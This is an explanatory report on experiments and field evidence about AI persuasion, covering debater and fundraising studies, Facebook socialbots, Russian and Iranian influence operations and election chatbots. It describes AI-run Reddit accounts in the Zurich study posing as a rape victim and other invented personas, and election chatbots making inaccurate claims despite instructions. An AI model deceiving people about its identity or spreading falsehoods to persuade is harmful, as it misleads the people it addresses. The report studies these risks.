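In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and received a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the persuadee, and what the AI would have said in their place at any point. This was the first feedback they had received on their persuasiveness. Coaching narrowed the gap, but AI still led by 4.1 points.

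The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the speed and message length of the debaters in the first experiment. Speed was simple to control, because the software could hold back each message. Length was harder, because models obey a word limit only loosely. The team therefore changed the instruction every day. If E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed, the next day's target was

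(E − pM)/(1 − p).

Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words, and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40 per cent of its conversations. The new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6, or 45 words. If the model averages 45 over the remaining conversations, its overall average will be 51.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |
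| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |

When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. This suggests that its arguments were not much better than theirs per word, and that the unrestricted AI won by producing far more of them. Over six messages, the unrestricted AI would write about 1,760 words and a coached debater about 350.

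An employer who wants to change minds through text has little reason to care whether a persuader succeeds through wit or volume. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that campaigns and companies could use AI to replace the professionals who write to people for them, not just to assist them. But the difference between wit and volume matters to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they accept that machines far outperform people at tasks where human limits such as speed are decisive. The experiment suggests that typed persuasion is one of these tasks.

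Under their prediction, the humans can also work in teams and use simple tools, which these experiments did not allow. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A fundraising office would normally let staff paste in prepared paragraphs, as many customer service departments do. Three debaters with a good file of prepared answers might have matched much of AI's volume. The researchers acknowledge that their interface may have slowed people down, but they did not test by how much.

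### Why more claims persuaded more people

Hackenburg and colleagues favour claim density as the explanation. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and restricted AI about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasive effect. The relationship was as strong among the human groups as among the AI groups.

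On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the number of claims adds about the same amount. If the drop from 37 claims to 12 caused the whole 4.2-point loss, each doubling would add about 2.6 points. Going from 10 claims to 20 would help as much as going from 40 to 80, so a persuader who already makes many claims would gain less from each extra one.

The persuadees' ratings support the same conclusion. The restrictions lowered their ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points. If AI had won through warmth, the latter two ratings should have fallen more.

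The team also compared individual conversations with similar numbers of claims. When restricted AI was excluded, AI's remaining advantage over people was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. When it was included, people had an estimated advantage of 1.4 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. People may therefore have been at least as persuasive as AI when both made a similar number of claims.

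This is strong correlational evidence, but nobody varied the number of claims alone. The restrictions changed the length and speed of the AI's replies as well as the number of claims, and they made the AI seem more human to the people it was trying to persuade. A fast, long reply may also leave the reader less time to think of objections. When the researchers analysed the number of words and the number of claims together, claims were more closely related to persuasion, which suggests that length alone doesn't explain the effect. A better test would compare long messages that contain few claims with equally long ones that contain many.

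It is also unclear why more claims would help. Each might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, in which case they would not need to weigh any of them.

Liu and colleagues had instead attributed AI's lead to confident language. In their quiz, Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more than people did, and quiz takers more often followed persuaders who used such words. In the policy conversations, AI used fewer of these words than people did, and controlling for them did not reduce its lead. Perhaps confident language matters more in a trivia quiz, where there may be few facts to offer on either side, than in a long argument about policy.

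Human persuaders did not make up for using fewer facts by taking a more personal approach. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. The persuaders chose their own approach, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

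Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated as accurate ones with persuasion and with persuadees' sense of having learned a lot. The total number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in the groups' persuasive effects, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

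This weakens one hopeful reading of the study. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who argues that persuasion through facts is "good news for human reasonableness" because, if persuasion requires evidence, what people can be persuaded of will ultimately depend on what someone can reasonably claim about reality. Stafford's earlier post, *Language models are persuasive*, argued that the models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, but on a new scale.

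Stafford is right that the method is ordinary. But the truth limits what AI can persuade people of only if they notice false claims, and these participants mostly did not. They had about 14 minutes and no particular reason to check anything. Opponents and journalists can expose a false claim made in public, but they don't see a private chat. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend less on its audience than on the people who build and deploy the models.

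### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment measured donations to the charity Save the Children rather than opinions. Participants talked to one of 18 professional canvassers, to Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, to an AI about something else. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers were recruited through AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

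The team instructed Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve, a strategy that had worked well in the team's earlier research on political action. The median conversation lasted 10 minutes. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and Claude an extra 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95 per cent confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and Claude's donors gave about 13 pence more on average.

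The June version of the study put AI's lead at 10.8 pence, as Clark reported at the time, and the November revision raised it to 14.7. AI was clearly ahead in both versions, but the change is a reason not to rely too much on the exact figure.

Persuadees also rated their partner on seven techniques that might encourage giving, including stirring emotions and helping people plan how they would donate. Claude scored higher on all seven, with the largest difference on planning. This consistency may partly reflect a general impression, because someone who has just given away most of a bonus may remember the whole conversation as convincing.

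Linch objects that the study greatly overstates this result, because people who give away a fraction of a pound may behave differently with larger sums. AppcoUK's past figures work out at about £36.50 per donor, more than 30 times the entire bonus in the experiment. Giving away 40 pence of a bonus they have just received requires little trust from participants, but a donor who gives £36.50 has to believe that the canvasser is genuine and be able to afford the loss if not.

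The canvassers normally speak to people, so they were also working in an unfamiliar medium, while Claude used a strategy that researchers had already tested in text conversations. The result is therefore good evidence that an organisation raising small sums by chat could do better with AI than with these canvassers, but weak evidence that AI could match them at their usual job.

### What remained months later

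In September 2026, the researchers ran an unplanned follow-up with the persuadees. In it, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their attitudes again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (points) | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
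| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About a seventh of AI's effect remained, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still statistically significant. AI's larger initial effect had therefore not faded faster than the humans' effect, as it might have if people had given in to the volume of text without thinking it over.

In the team's earlier experiments, the effect of conversations with GPT-4o shrank to about two fifths of its initial size after a month. If it kept shrinking at that rate, almost nothing would remain after ten months. The comparison is rough, since the models and topics differed, but it suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts.

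Hackenburg and colleagues argue that careless answers, or people telling researchers what they want to hear, can't easily explain effects that last for months. This is a fair argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but it applies less to the 11 points that disappeared. Some of those could have come from politeness towards a partner who had just spent 15 minutes arguing the case.

Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. The researchers then detected no remaining effect on giving from either Claude or the canvassers. This matters little to a charity that collects the money on the day, but much more to one that wants monthly gifts. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effects, but the quiz takers' growing resistance to Claude suggests that repetition could also make persuasion less effective. The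 researchers have not yet tested this with political opinions.

### Other media, other persuaders and unwilling listeners

All of these conversations took place in text, where an advantage in speed matters most. A debater took about 95 seconds to produce a 54-word message, but could have spoken nearly 240 words in that time at an ordinary pace of around 150 words a minute. A talking AI would also have to slow down to a pace that people can follow. If claim density explains AI's lead, that lead should therefore be smaller in speech, though AI might still remember more facts.

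Hackenburg and colleagues note that being seen and heard could also help people build rapport, but they cite two reasons for doubt. In large experiments, political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing, and adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. Neither finding covers courtrooms or face-to-face meetings.

The persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Much written persuasion is between people who know each other, as when a friend asks a friend to vote or a doctor writes to a patient. The study therefore does not test trust built over a relationship, the barrier Frey and Osborne ended up emphasising. The researchers say that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already trusts.

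They also note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the groups they tested. Debaters and canvassers are reasonable stand-ins for people who argue about policy or ask for donations, but a good salesperson also works out what a customer wants, adjusts the offer and knows when to stop talking. In these experiments, nobody could change the policy to suit the listener.

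Linch's estimate of AI's overall ability is much lower, somewhere between the median person and the median professional. His definition of persuasion is broader and includes building relationships, capturing attention and influencing large groups. He grants that AI beats experts at narrow tasks in "quite contrived set-ups", but gives more weight to how little AI persuasion he sees in the world. That may reflect poor reach rather than poor skill, since even a highly skilled persuader has little visible influence if few people enter the conversation. He also thinks that experiments may understate what the models can do, because practical and ethical constraints limit what researchers can ask of them.

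Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls such experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because the subjects volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default. He adds that people who are willing to take part probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This is doubtful, since someone who does surveys for £12 an hour may hold firm views on immigration or tax. His point about attention is stronger, because although random assignment makes the comparison between AI and people fair, every subject had agreed to have a conversation.

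Stafford makes a similar point in the commentary that Techdirt quotes. People can choose whether to open themselves to persuasion, and taking part in the study involved an average of 14 minutes of conversation. Simon (2026) goes further in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calling persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention much harder to get. Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree, observing that the number of people who see online content varies far more than its persuasiveness, and that such long conversations are hard to obtain without paying for them. People might also start to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated, although the researchers cite evidence that labelling messages this way has not made them less persuasive so far.

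## Automated accounts on social networks

Unlike the participants in the persuasion experiments, someone scrolling through a social network has not agreed to a conversation and can leave at any moment. Before an automated account can change such a person's opinion, other users have to accept it as human, or at least not report it, and its messages then have to get the person's attention.

An automated account's success at one step of persuasion is weak evidence that it will succeed at the next. Spambots, which post links and advertisements in bulk, get some attention without convincing anyone that they are people. Socialbots, which are software-run accounts that pass for people, can collect hundreds of friends without changing anyone's mind. Reach, the share of targeted people who see a message, also limits how much even a very skilled persuader can change overall opinion. If posts reach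 1 per cent of voters and move each of those voters by 10 points on a 100-point scale, average opinion moves by a tenth of a point.

### Simple scripts that made friends

In *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues (2011) describe running 102 socialbots on Facebook for eight weeks. The software could read a page, post a message and send a friend request, but it could not converse. Its status updates were random quotations from a website.

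A central program directed the bots in stages. They first befriended one another, because a profile with no friends puts people off. Each then sent 25 friend requests a day to strangers chosen at random, few enough to avoid Facebook's tests for automated use. Finally, the bots sent requests to the friends of everyone who had accepted.

The bots sent friend requests to 5,053 strangers, and 976 (19.3 per cent) accepted. The acceptance rate was 22.3 per cent for bots with female profiles and 15.9 per cent for those with male profiles. In the last stage, the bots sent requests to 3,517 friends of their new friends. Boshmaf and colleagues reported that 1,921 (54.6 per cent) accepted. The Register (2011) reported 2,079 (59 per cent), which, added to the 976 strangers, matches the paper's overall total of 3,055. About 80 per cent of the people who shared the most friends with a bot accepted.

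A shared friend makes a stranger look vetted, even though the friend may have accepted the stranger's request without thinking. But the higher acceptance rate among people who shared a friend with the bot probably overstates this effect. The people approached last were friends of people who accept strangers, and may have been similarly willing to do so. People with hundreds of friends also accept requests more readily and are more likely to share friends with a bot.

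Shared friends also helped bots reach particular people. *The Security of Organizations and Individuals in Online Social Networks* (2016) reports on three Facebook bots that each had ten targets in an organisation. The bots first sent friend requests to 457 of the targets' friends, and 171 accepted. Five of the first bot's targets then accepted, as did seven of the second's and four of the third's. Facebook disabled a fourth bot.

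Facebook blocked only 20 of Boshmaf's 102 bots, after users reported them as spam. All 20 had female profiles. In an earlier pilot, where the bots had no initial friendships or status updates, it blocked 14 of 15 accounts. So in 2011, a few friends and some random quotations were enough for a bot to pass for a person. But accepting a friend request is a small commitment, and the bots never tried to persuade anyone.

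### Russian accounts in the 2016 US election

The best evidence on whether covert accounts change opinions concerns messages from before the chatbot era. During the 2016 US election campaign, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) matched surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users with the posts in their feeds. These users gave their views in April 2016 and again just before the election, and the polling company YouGov later asked how they had voted.

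The campaign may have reached many people, but posts from news organisations and politicians far outnumbered its own in users' feeds. Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one of the campaign's posts in their feeds over eight months. In the final month, when the Russian accounts were busiest, the median user received none of their posts. The average user received about 4 a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

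One per cent of users, about 15 people in the sample, received 70 per cent of the posts, and 10 per cent received 98 per cent. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. The campaign therefore mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, the candidate it favoured.

To look for an effect on opinions, the researchers estimated

change in opinion = a + b × ln(1 + number of Russian posts in the feed),

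where b measures the relationship with exposure. The logarithm allows for diminishing returns, so an increase from 0 to 9 posts counts as much as one from 9 to 99. They also ran a version that only distinguished people who had received at least one post from those who had received none.

Neither version was meaningfully related to people's positions on eight issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. The predicted effect of all the exposure on Trump's vote was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. For comparison, Trump beat Hillary Clinton by 0.77 points in Wisconsin and about 0.2 points in Michigan.

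These results rule out a large effect more firmly than a modest one. Eady and colleagues could exclude a relationship stronger than 0.2 standard deviations for all but one of 18 measures of opinion. If the standard deviation is 25 points, an effect of up to 5 points is still possible. That is not far below what Hackenburg and colleagues found in their British experiments, where a single message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points. Eady and colleagues' estimates were much closer to zero, at around 0.05 standard deviations.

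Nobody assigned the posts at random, so the study cannot establish cause and effect. Its estimates depend heavily on the few people who received most of the posts, and a post in someone's feed may have gone unread. The data do not cover Facebook, shared images and videos, or hacking. News of the interference may have damaged trust in elections, even if the posts changed no votes.

An earlier study by Christopher Bail and colleagues also found no clear effect of contact with Russian accounts, but it covered only one month in late 2017, after Twitter had removed many of those accounts. The later study is therefore stronger evidence about the election.

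A language model could have improved the Russian operators' English, but bad English was not their main problem. Most of the Russian posts reached people through retweets, and better posts might have earned more of them. Those posts would still have had to compete with more than a hundred posts a day from news organisations and politicians.

### A covert experiment on Reddit

Getting attention is much easier on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment at least partly changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". Researchers at the University of Zurich tested language models there on people who did not know they were in an experiment, and summarised the results in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

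From November 2024 to March 2025, accounts that the researchers controlled replied to 1,061 posts. Software first removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three versions of the system, which drafted 16 replies. Another language model compared the drafts in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the account posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

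The generic version was given only the post. The personalised version was also given a language model's guesses at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third version was GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

| Persuader | Replies that earned a delta | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
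|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Fine-tuned on successful comments | 9.0% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human users | 2.7% | – | – |

The researchers calculated the percentiles from the success rates of all users with at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The personalised version's rate was higher than that of 99.4 per cent of these users. The experts were regular users who had earned at least 30 deltas.

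Personal information made no detectable difference, which fits the small effect it had in Hackenburg and colleagues' larger experiments. Training to imitate successful comments roughly halved the success rate. The comparison is imperfect because the other two versions used three language models instead of one. Even so, this is a second case in which training a persuader to copy past successes worked poorly.

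The rates cover only 478 posts, because the researchers excluded those that had since been deleted. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI earned roughly 70 deltas on the remaining posts. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, its success rate across all 1,061 posts would have been about 6.6 per cent, still more than twice the human rate but well short of the 99th percentile. The true rate is probably higher, since The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments.

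The AI could also invent personal histories, an advantage that honest users lack. According to the forum's moderators, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement, among others. A story from someone who appears to have lived through an event can be more persuasive than an argument from a stranger. The results therefore don't show how much of the accounts' persuasiveness came from skill at arguing and how much came from lying.

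The team reported that no user ever suggested the comments came from an AI. The accounts also gathered more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. The deltas indicate that the comments were persuasive, but the posters had asked strangers to change their minds, and a delta is an immediate public acknowledgement that may not reflect a lasting change.

The moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards and told the forum's users in April 2025, writing, "We think this was wrong" (Live Science, *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users to see if they could change their minds*). The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The team then abandoned its plans to publish.

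### Two percentiles from the same forum

OpenAI has tested its models on material from r/ChangeMyView without posting anything there. It described the method in its safety reports for o1 and o3-mini, published in late 2024 and early 2025. The models wrote replies to old posts, and human evaluators rated these alongside persuasive replies by people. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI concluded that the models argued well but were not clearly superhuman, which it defined as above the 95th percentile.

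OpenAI's percentile is the chance that a randomly chosen reply by the model gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one. The Zurich team instead compared the AI's average success with that of individual users. A persuader can have higher average success than 99 per cent of users and still lose many comparisons between single replies, because a reply's success depends heavily on the post and the reader.

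On the Zurich figures, an AI reply has an 18 per cent chance of earning a delta and a human reply has a 2.7 per cent chance. If one of each is compared, only the AI succeeds in 17.5 per cent of cases (0.18 × 0.973) and only the human in 2.2 per cent (0.82 × 0.027). The other 80.3 per cent are ties, nearly always because neither reply earns a delta. If each side gets half the ties, the AI wins 58 per cent of the comparisons. The same success rates therefore put the AI at the 99th percentile of users or the 58th percentile of replies. OpenAI's figure is higher than 58 partly because ratings on a scale produce fewer ties than deltas do.

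The tests differed in other ways too. OpenAI compared its models with replies that had already proved persuasive, while the Zurich team's average included all comments, even hurried ones. OpenAI's evaluators judged someone else's argument, whereas Reddit posters had to admit that their own opinion had changed. The Zurich system also chose the best of 16 drafts. The two percentiles therefore don't conflict, and neither shows that AI is more persuasive than 99 per cent of people.

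### Influence operations that use ChatGPT

Governments and the companies they hire do not have to disclose their experiments, so much of what outsiders know about their use of AI comes from OpenAI's reports on the accounts it bans. OpenAI rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it. Ben Nimmo devised the scale for the Brookings Institution in 2020 and later led investigations into such operations at OpenAI.

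| Category | What happens | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Activity stays on one platform, among the operation's own accounts | "Tech and Tariffs", linked to China |
| 2 | Activity appears on several platforms without spreading, or spreads on only one | – |
| 3 | Real users spread it on several platforms | International Burke Institute, linked to Russia (low end) |
| 4 | News media outside the social networks pick it up | "Bogus Bylines", linked to Iran |
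| 5 | Politicians or celebrities respond to it or repeat it | "Dark Clark", linked to Russia |
| 6 | It leads to a change of policy or a risk of violence | – |

A high rating is not evidence of persuasion. An official who denounces a hoax spreads it further, which can raise its rating even if no one believes it.

OpenAI exposed five early operations in May 2024, and all rated poorly, with none scoring above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Nimmo told LAist at the time that AI helped operators write more and translate better, but did not solve their main problem, distribution.

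OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes people, probably in China, who ordered short comments and cartoons about American trade policy in bulk. Fake accounts then posted them on X, where most got little or no response. A second group spread claims that data centres were raising household electricity bills. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence that either campaign had shifted public opinion.

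Other operators tried to gain credibility by building a fake institution. The International Burke Institute claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of 36 sampled articles on its website were copies of other people's work. *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the site also listed Council experts who had never heard of the institute. The institute's social media posts got few views, but Telegram channels connected with the operation had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Follower counts can mislead, though. In another case, OpenAI warned that an account with 17,000 followers had probably been stolen from its original owner.

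In October 2026, OpenAI reported the first two influence operations that it considered high-impact. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, describes both. One, Dark Clark, is named after Mia Clark, the invented head of a Latin American research centre that Russian operators apparently controlled. The centre employed real researchers in the region, who seem not to have known whom they were working for. The operators also spread faked audio clips. In one, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said that the government was about to cut off the water to La Paz, which the government denied.

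The operation had its widest success by tricking schools in Peru. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority and persuaded some schools to hold events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news outlet reported on one of the events, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

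AI contributed less to this than the rating might suggest. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes made up a minority of their work. Most of the research centre's original material came from its unwitting staff, as Antoniuk (2026) also reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

The Iranian operation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* calls "Bogus Bylines", relied much more on AI. Its operators invented at least seven journalists and used ChatGPT to pitch and polish articles, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran. They placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few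 years ago. The AI-written text succeeded in getting past editors, but many of the articles drew few comments or reactions from readers.

OpenAI found that operations that placed stories in established media generally reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. A news site already has readers who trust it, just as Boshmaf's targets already trusted their friends. Placing stories in the media does not depend on AI. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) that Chinese operators had also placed articles in Latin American newspapers.

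In a 2026 article in *Science*, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warn of "swarms" of fake accounts run by AI, each with a memory and a consistent personality. The accounts could join communities, try out different messages and coordinate without a person directing each post. They could also make a rare opinion look popular. People often judge what is normal by what others seem to think, so a swarm might shift opinions even if no single account is especially persuasive.

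This is a warning about what could happen. The operations OpenAI exposed in 2026 were much cruder, but some operators had begun to automate more of the work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts whose users asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms automatically and manage interactions there.

### Operations that nobody has caught

These cases may not be representative, because the most successful operations might never come to light. Suppose 10 of 100 operations succeed, and investigators catch 30 per cent of the failures but only 10 per cent of the successes. They will then know of 27 failures and one success, and may conclude that such operations hardly ever work.

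Investigators depend heavily on operators' mistakes. In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. They found these because some had accidentally posted the chatbot's standard refusals, which mention that it is an AI language model. Detection is also limited because OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products. When a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, it refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Someone who is refused can run an open model on a private computer, where no company monitors its use.

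The Zurich experiment strengthens the objection. It was in effect a covert operation that ran for months, and the users it targeted learned of it only because the researchers disclosed it.

However, it is hard to reach a large audience without attracting scrutiny. Ecuadorian fact-checkers examined one of Dark Clark's videos in March 2026, so the hoax was public knowledge about seven months before OpenAI named the operation behind it. Large successes may be easier to notice than small failures, even if the people responsible could still go unidentified. That would reverse the bias in the example above.

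The operators' own records also suggest that they had little solid evidence of their influence. In reports to their superiors, whom they had every reason to impress, the Russians sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. They would have had less need to do that if they had real successes to report. These records come only from operators careless enough to write them with ChatGPT, so better-run operations may have had more influence.

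Secrecy does not make messages more persuasive. Eady and colleagues cite research on open campaigns with large budgets and well-chosen audiences, which typically finds that they change voting by less than one percentage point. To swing a national election through ordinary posts, a hidden operation would have to be much more effective than these campaigns. The argument is weaker for small communities. An operation aimed at a town council or the members of a single union might need to win over only a few hundred people, a change too small for a national survey to detect.

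## Persuading voters in elections

An election campaign has some advantages over a covert operation, because it can work openly, buy advertising and contact voters by name. But it wins only if enough people in the right places vote differently on election day. It therefore has to persuade people who have not volunteered to listen and whose opinions may change back before they vote.

### Conversations about candidates

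*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that tested chatbots on voters before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. A fourth experiment tested them on a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

In the American experiment described in Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), 2,306 citizens first said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The researchers then randomly paired each participant with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates over three to five rounds of messages. They told the chatbot to be positive, respectful and factual, and to acknowledge the voter's views. Participants knew it would try to persuade them.

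Chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already supported the candidate the chatbots promoted, and had more effect on people who opposed that candidate. The Spokesman-Review reports that 1 in 25 participants in the United States changed their minds. One Trump supporter, after hearing about Harris's record on children's justice and consumer privacy in California, wrote that they "might just vote her instead". The experiments measured preferences and intentions, and did not track how people voted.

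About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. If that proportion held for the Americans who changed their minds, their share would fall from 1 in 25 to about 1 in 75. A campaign would therefore get much more from a conversation in the last week before the election than from the same conversation in the summer.

The effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements, according to Tadepalli. This comparison is indirect because the advertisement figures came from earlier experiments with different participants.

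Facts and evidence about policy worked better than talk about the candidates' personalities. But the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite their instructions. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) warn that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in the models' knowledge. A campaign using such a chatbot might unintentionally spread falsehoods.

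### Seven models against campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) made a more direct comparison with advertising. Its two experiments involved 19,145 people and seven models, all since superseded.

In the first experiment, in August 2025, chatbots argued either that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, or that the federal minimum wage should not rise to $15 an hour. Other participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing for the immigration policy, and a control group saw nothing political. The table shows how much each treatment raised the share of people who took the side it argued for.

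| Persuader | Immigration (percentage points) | Minimum wage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Video | 13.5 | 5.9 (estimate) |

The immigration result is more reliable than the minimum-wage result, because a software error replaced the minimum-wage advertisement with a blank page. The researchers instead took the advertisement's effect from an earlier experiment and adjusted for differences between the participants, which lowered it from 9.7 points to 5.9. The chatbots were more persuasive than the advertisement by either estimate.

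The second experiment, in November 2025, had no advertisement, and each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7 per cent of people to its side on average, GPT-5 15.6 per cent, Gemini 3 14.7 per cent and Grok 4 11.8 per cent. These averages have wide margins of error because the effects varied widely between issues and directions of persuasion, but Claude came first and Grok last on both issues.

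All four models were also better at persuading people towards the liberal position than the conservative one. For Claude, the figures were 26.2 and 11.8 points. The people they moved towards liberal positions had started out as conservatives, and vice versa, so the gap may reflect how firmly each group held its views rather than the models being better at liberal arguments.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), found Claude 3.5 and 3.7 about as persuasive as videos. The later models may simply be better persuaders, but they also had different instructions and wrote far more, with a median of 614 words per conversation in the first of the new experiments, compared with fewer than 300 in the old ones.

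Reading 614 words takes more than two minutes, and participants also had to write replies. An advertisement that has two thirds of the effect and takes under a minute may be a better use of a voter's attention.

The new experiments also complicate the idea that AI persuades by supplying many facts. Chen and colleagues used the information prompt that had worked best in the British experiments and found that, on average, it did no better than a plain instruction to persuade. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0.

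In a further analysis of 4,790 conversations, citing sources and numbers had almost no relationship with how much people changed their views. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive relationship. The models may have suggested actions mainly to people who were already being persuaded, so this association does not show that the suggestions changed anyone's mind. But it suggests that a campaign cannot assume the same tactics will work with every model.

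### How campaigns used AI in the 2026 midterms

In a March 2026 survey of American political consultants by their trade association, 57 per cent said they used AI daily, mainly for internal tasks such as drafting proposals and summarising research (AAPC, 2026). Republican campaigns also paid for simulated voters. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes a platform, Aaru, that uses AI agents to imitate an area's electorate, then polls the agents or predicts how they would respond to an advertisement. Such tools may help a campaign choose a message, but they do not deliver it to voters.

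According to Tadepalli, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it by Republicans, and admitted that the advertisements weren't very effective. This spending is a poor measure of AI persuasion because an AI-generated video, like any other video, can't answer a voter's objections. There is little reason to expect it to work much better than an ordinary advertisement with the same message.

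Text-message chatbots come closer to what the experiments tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns load them with approved material and that they can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one although he called himself "personally pretty against AI".

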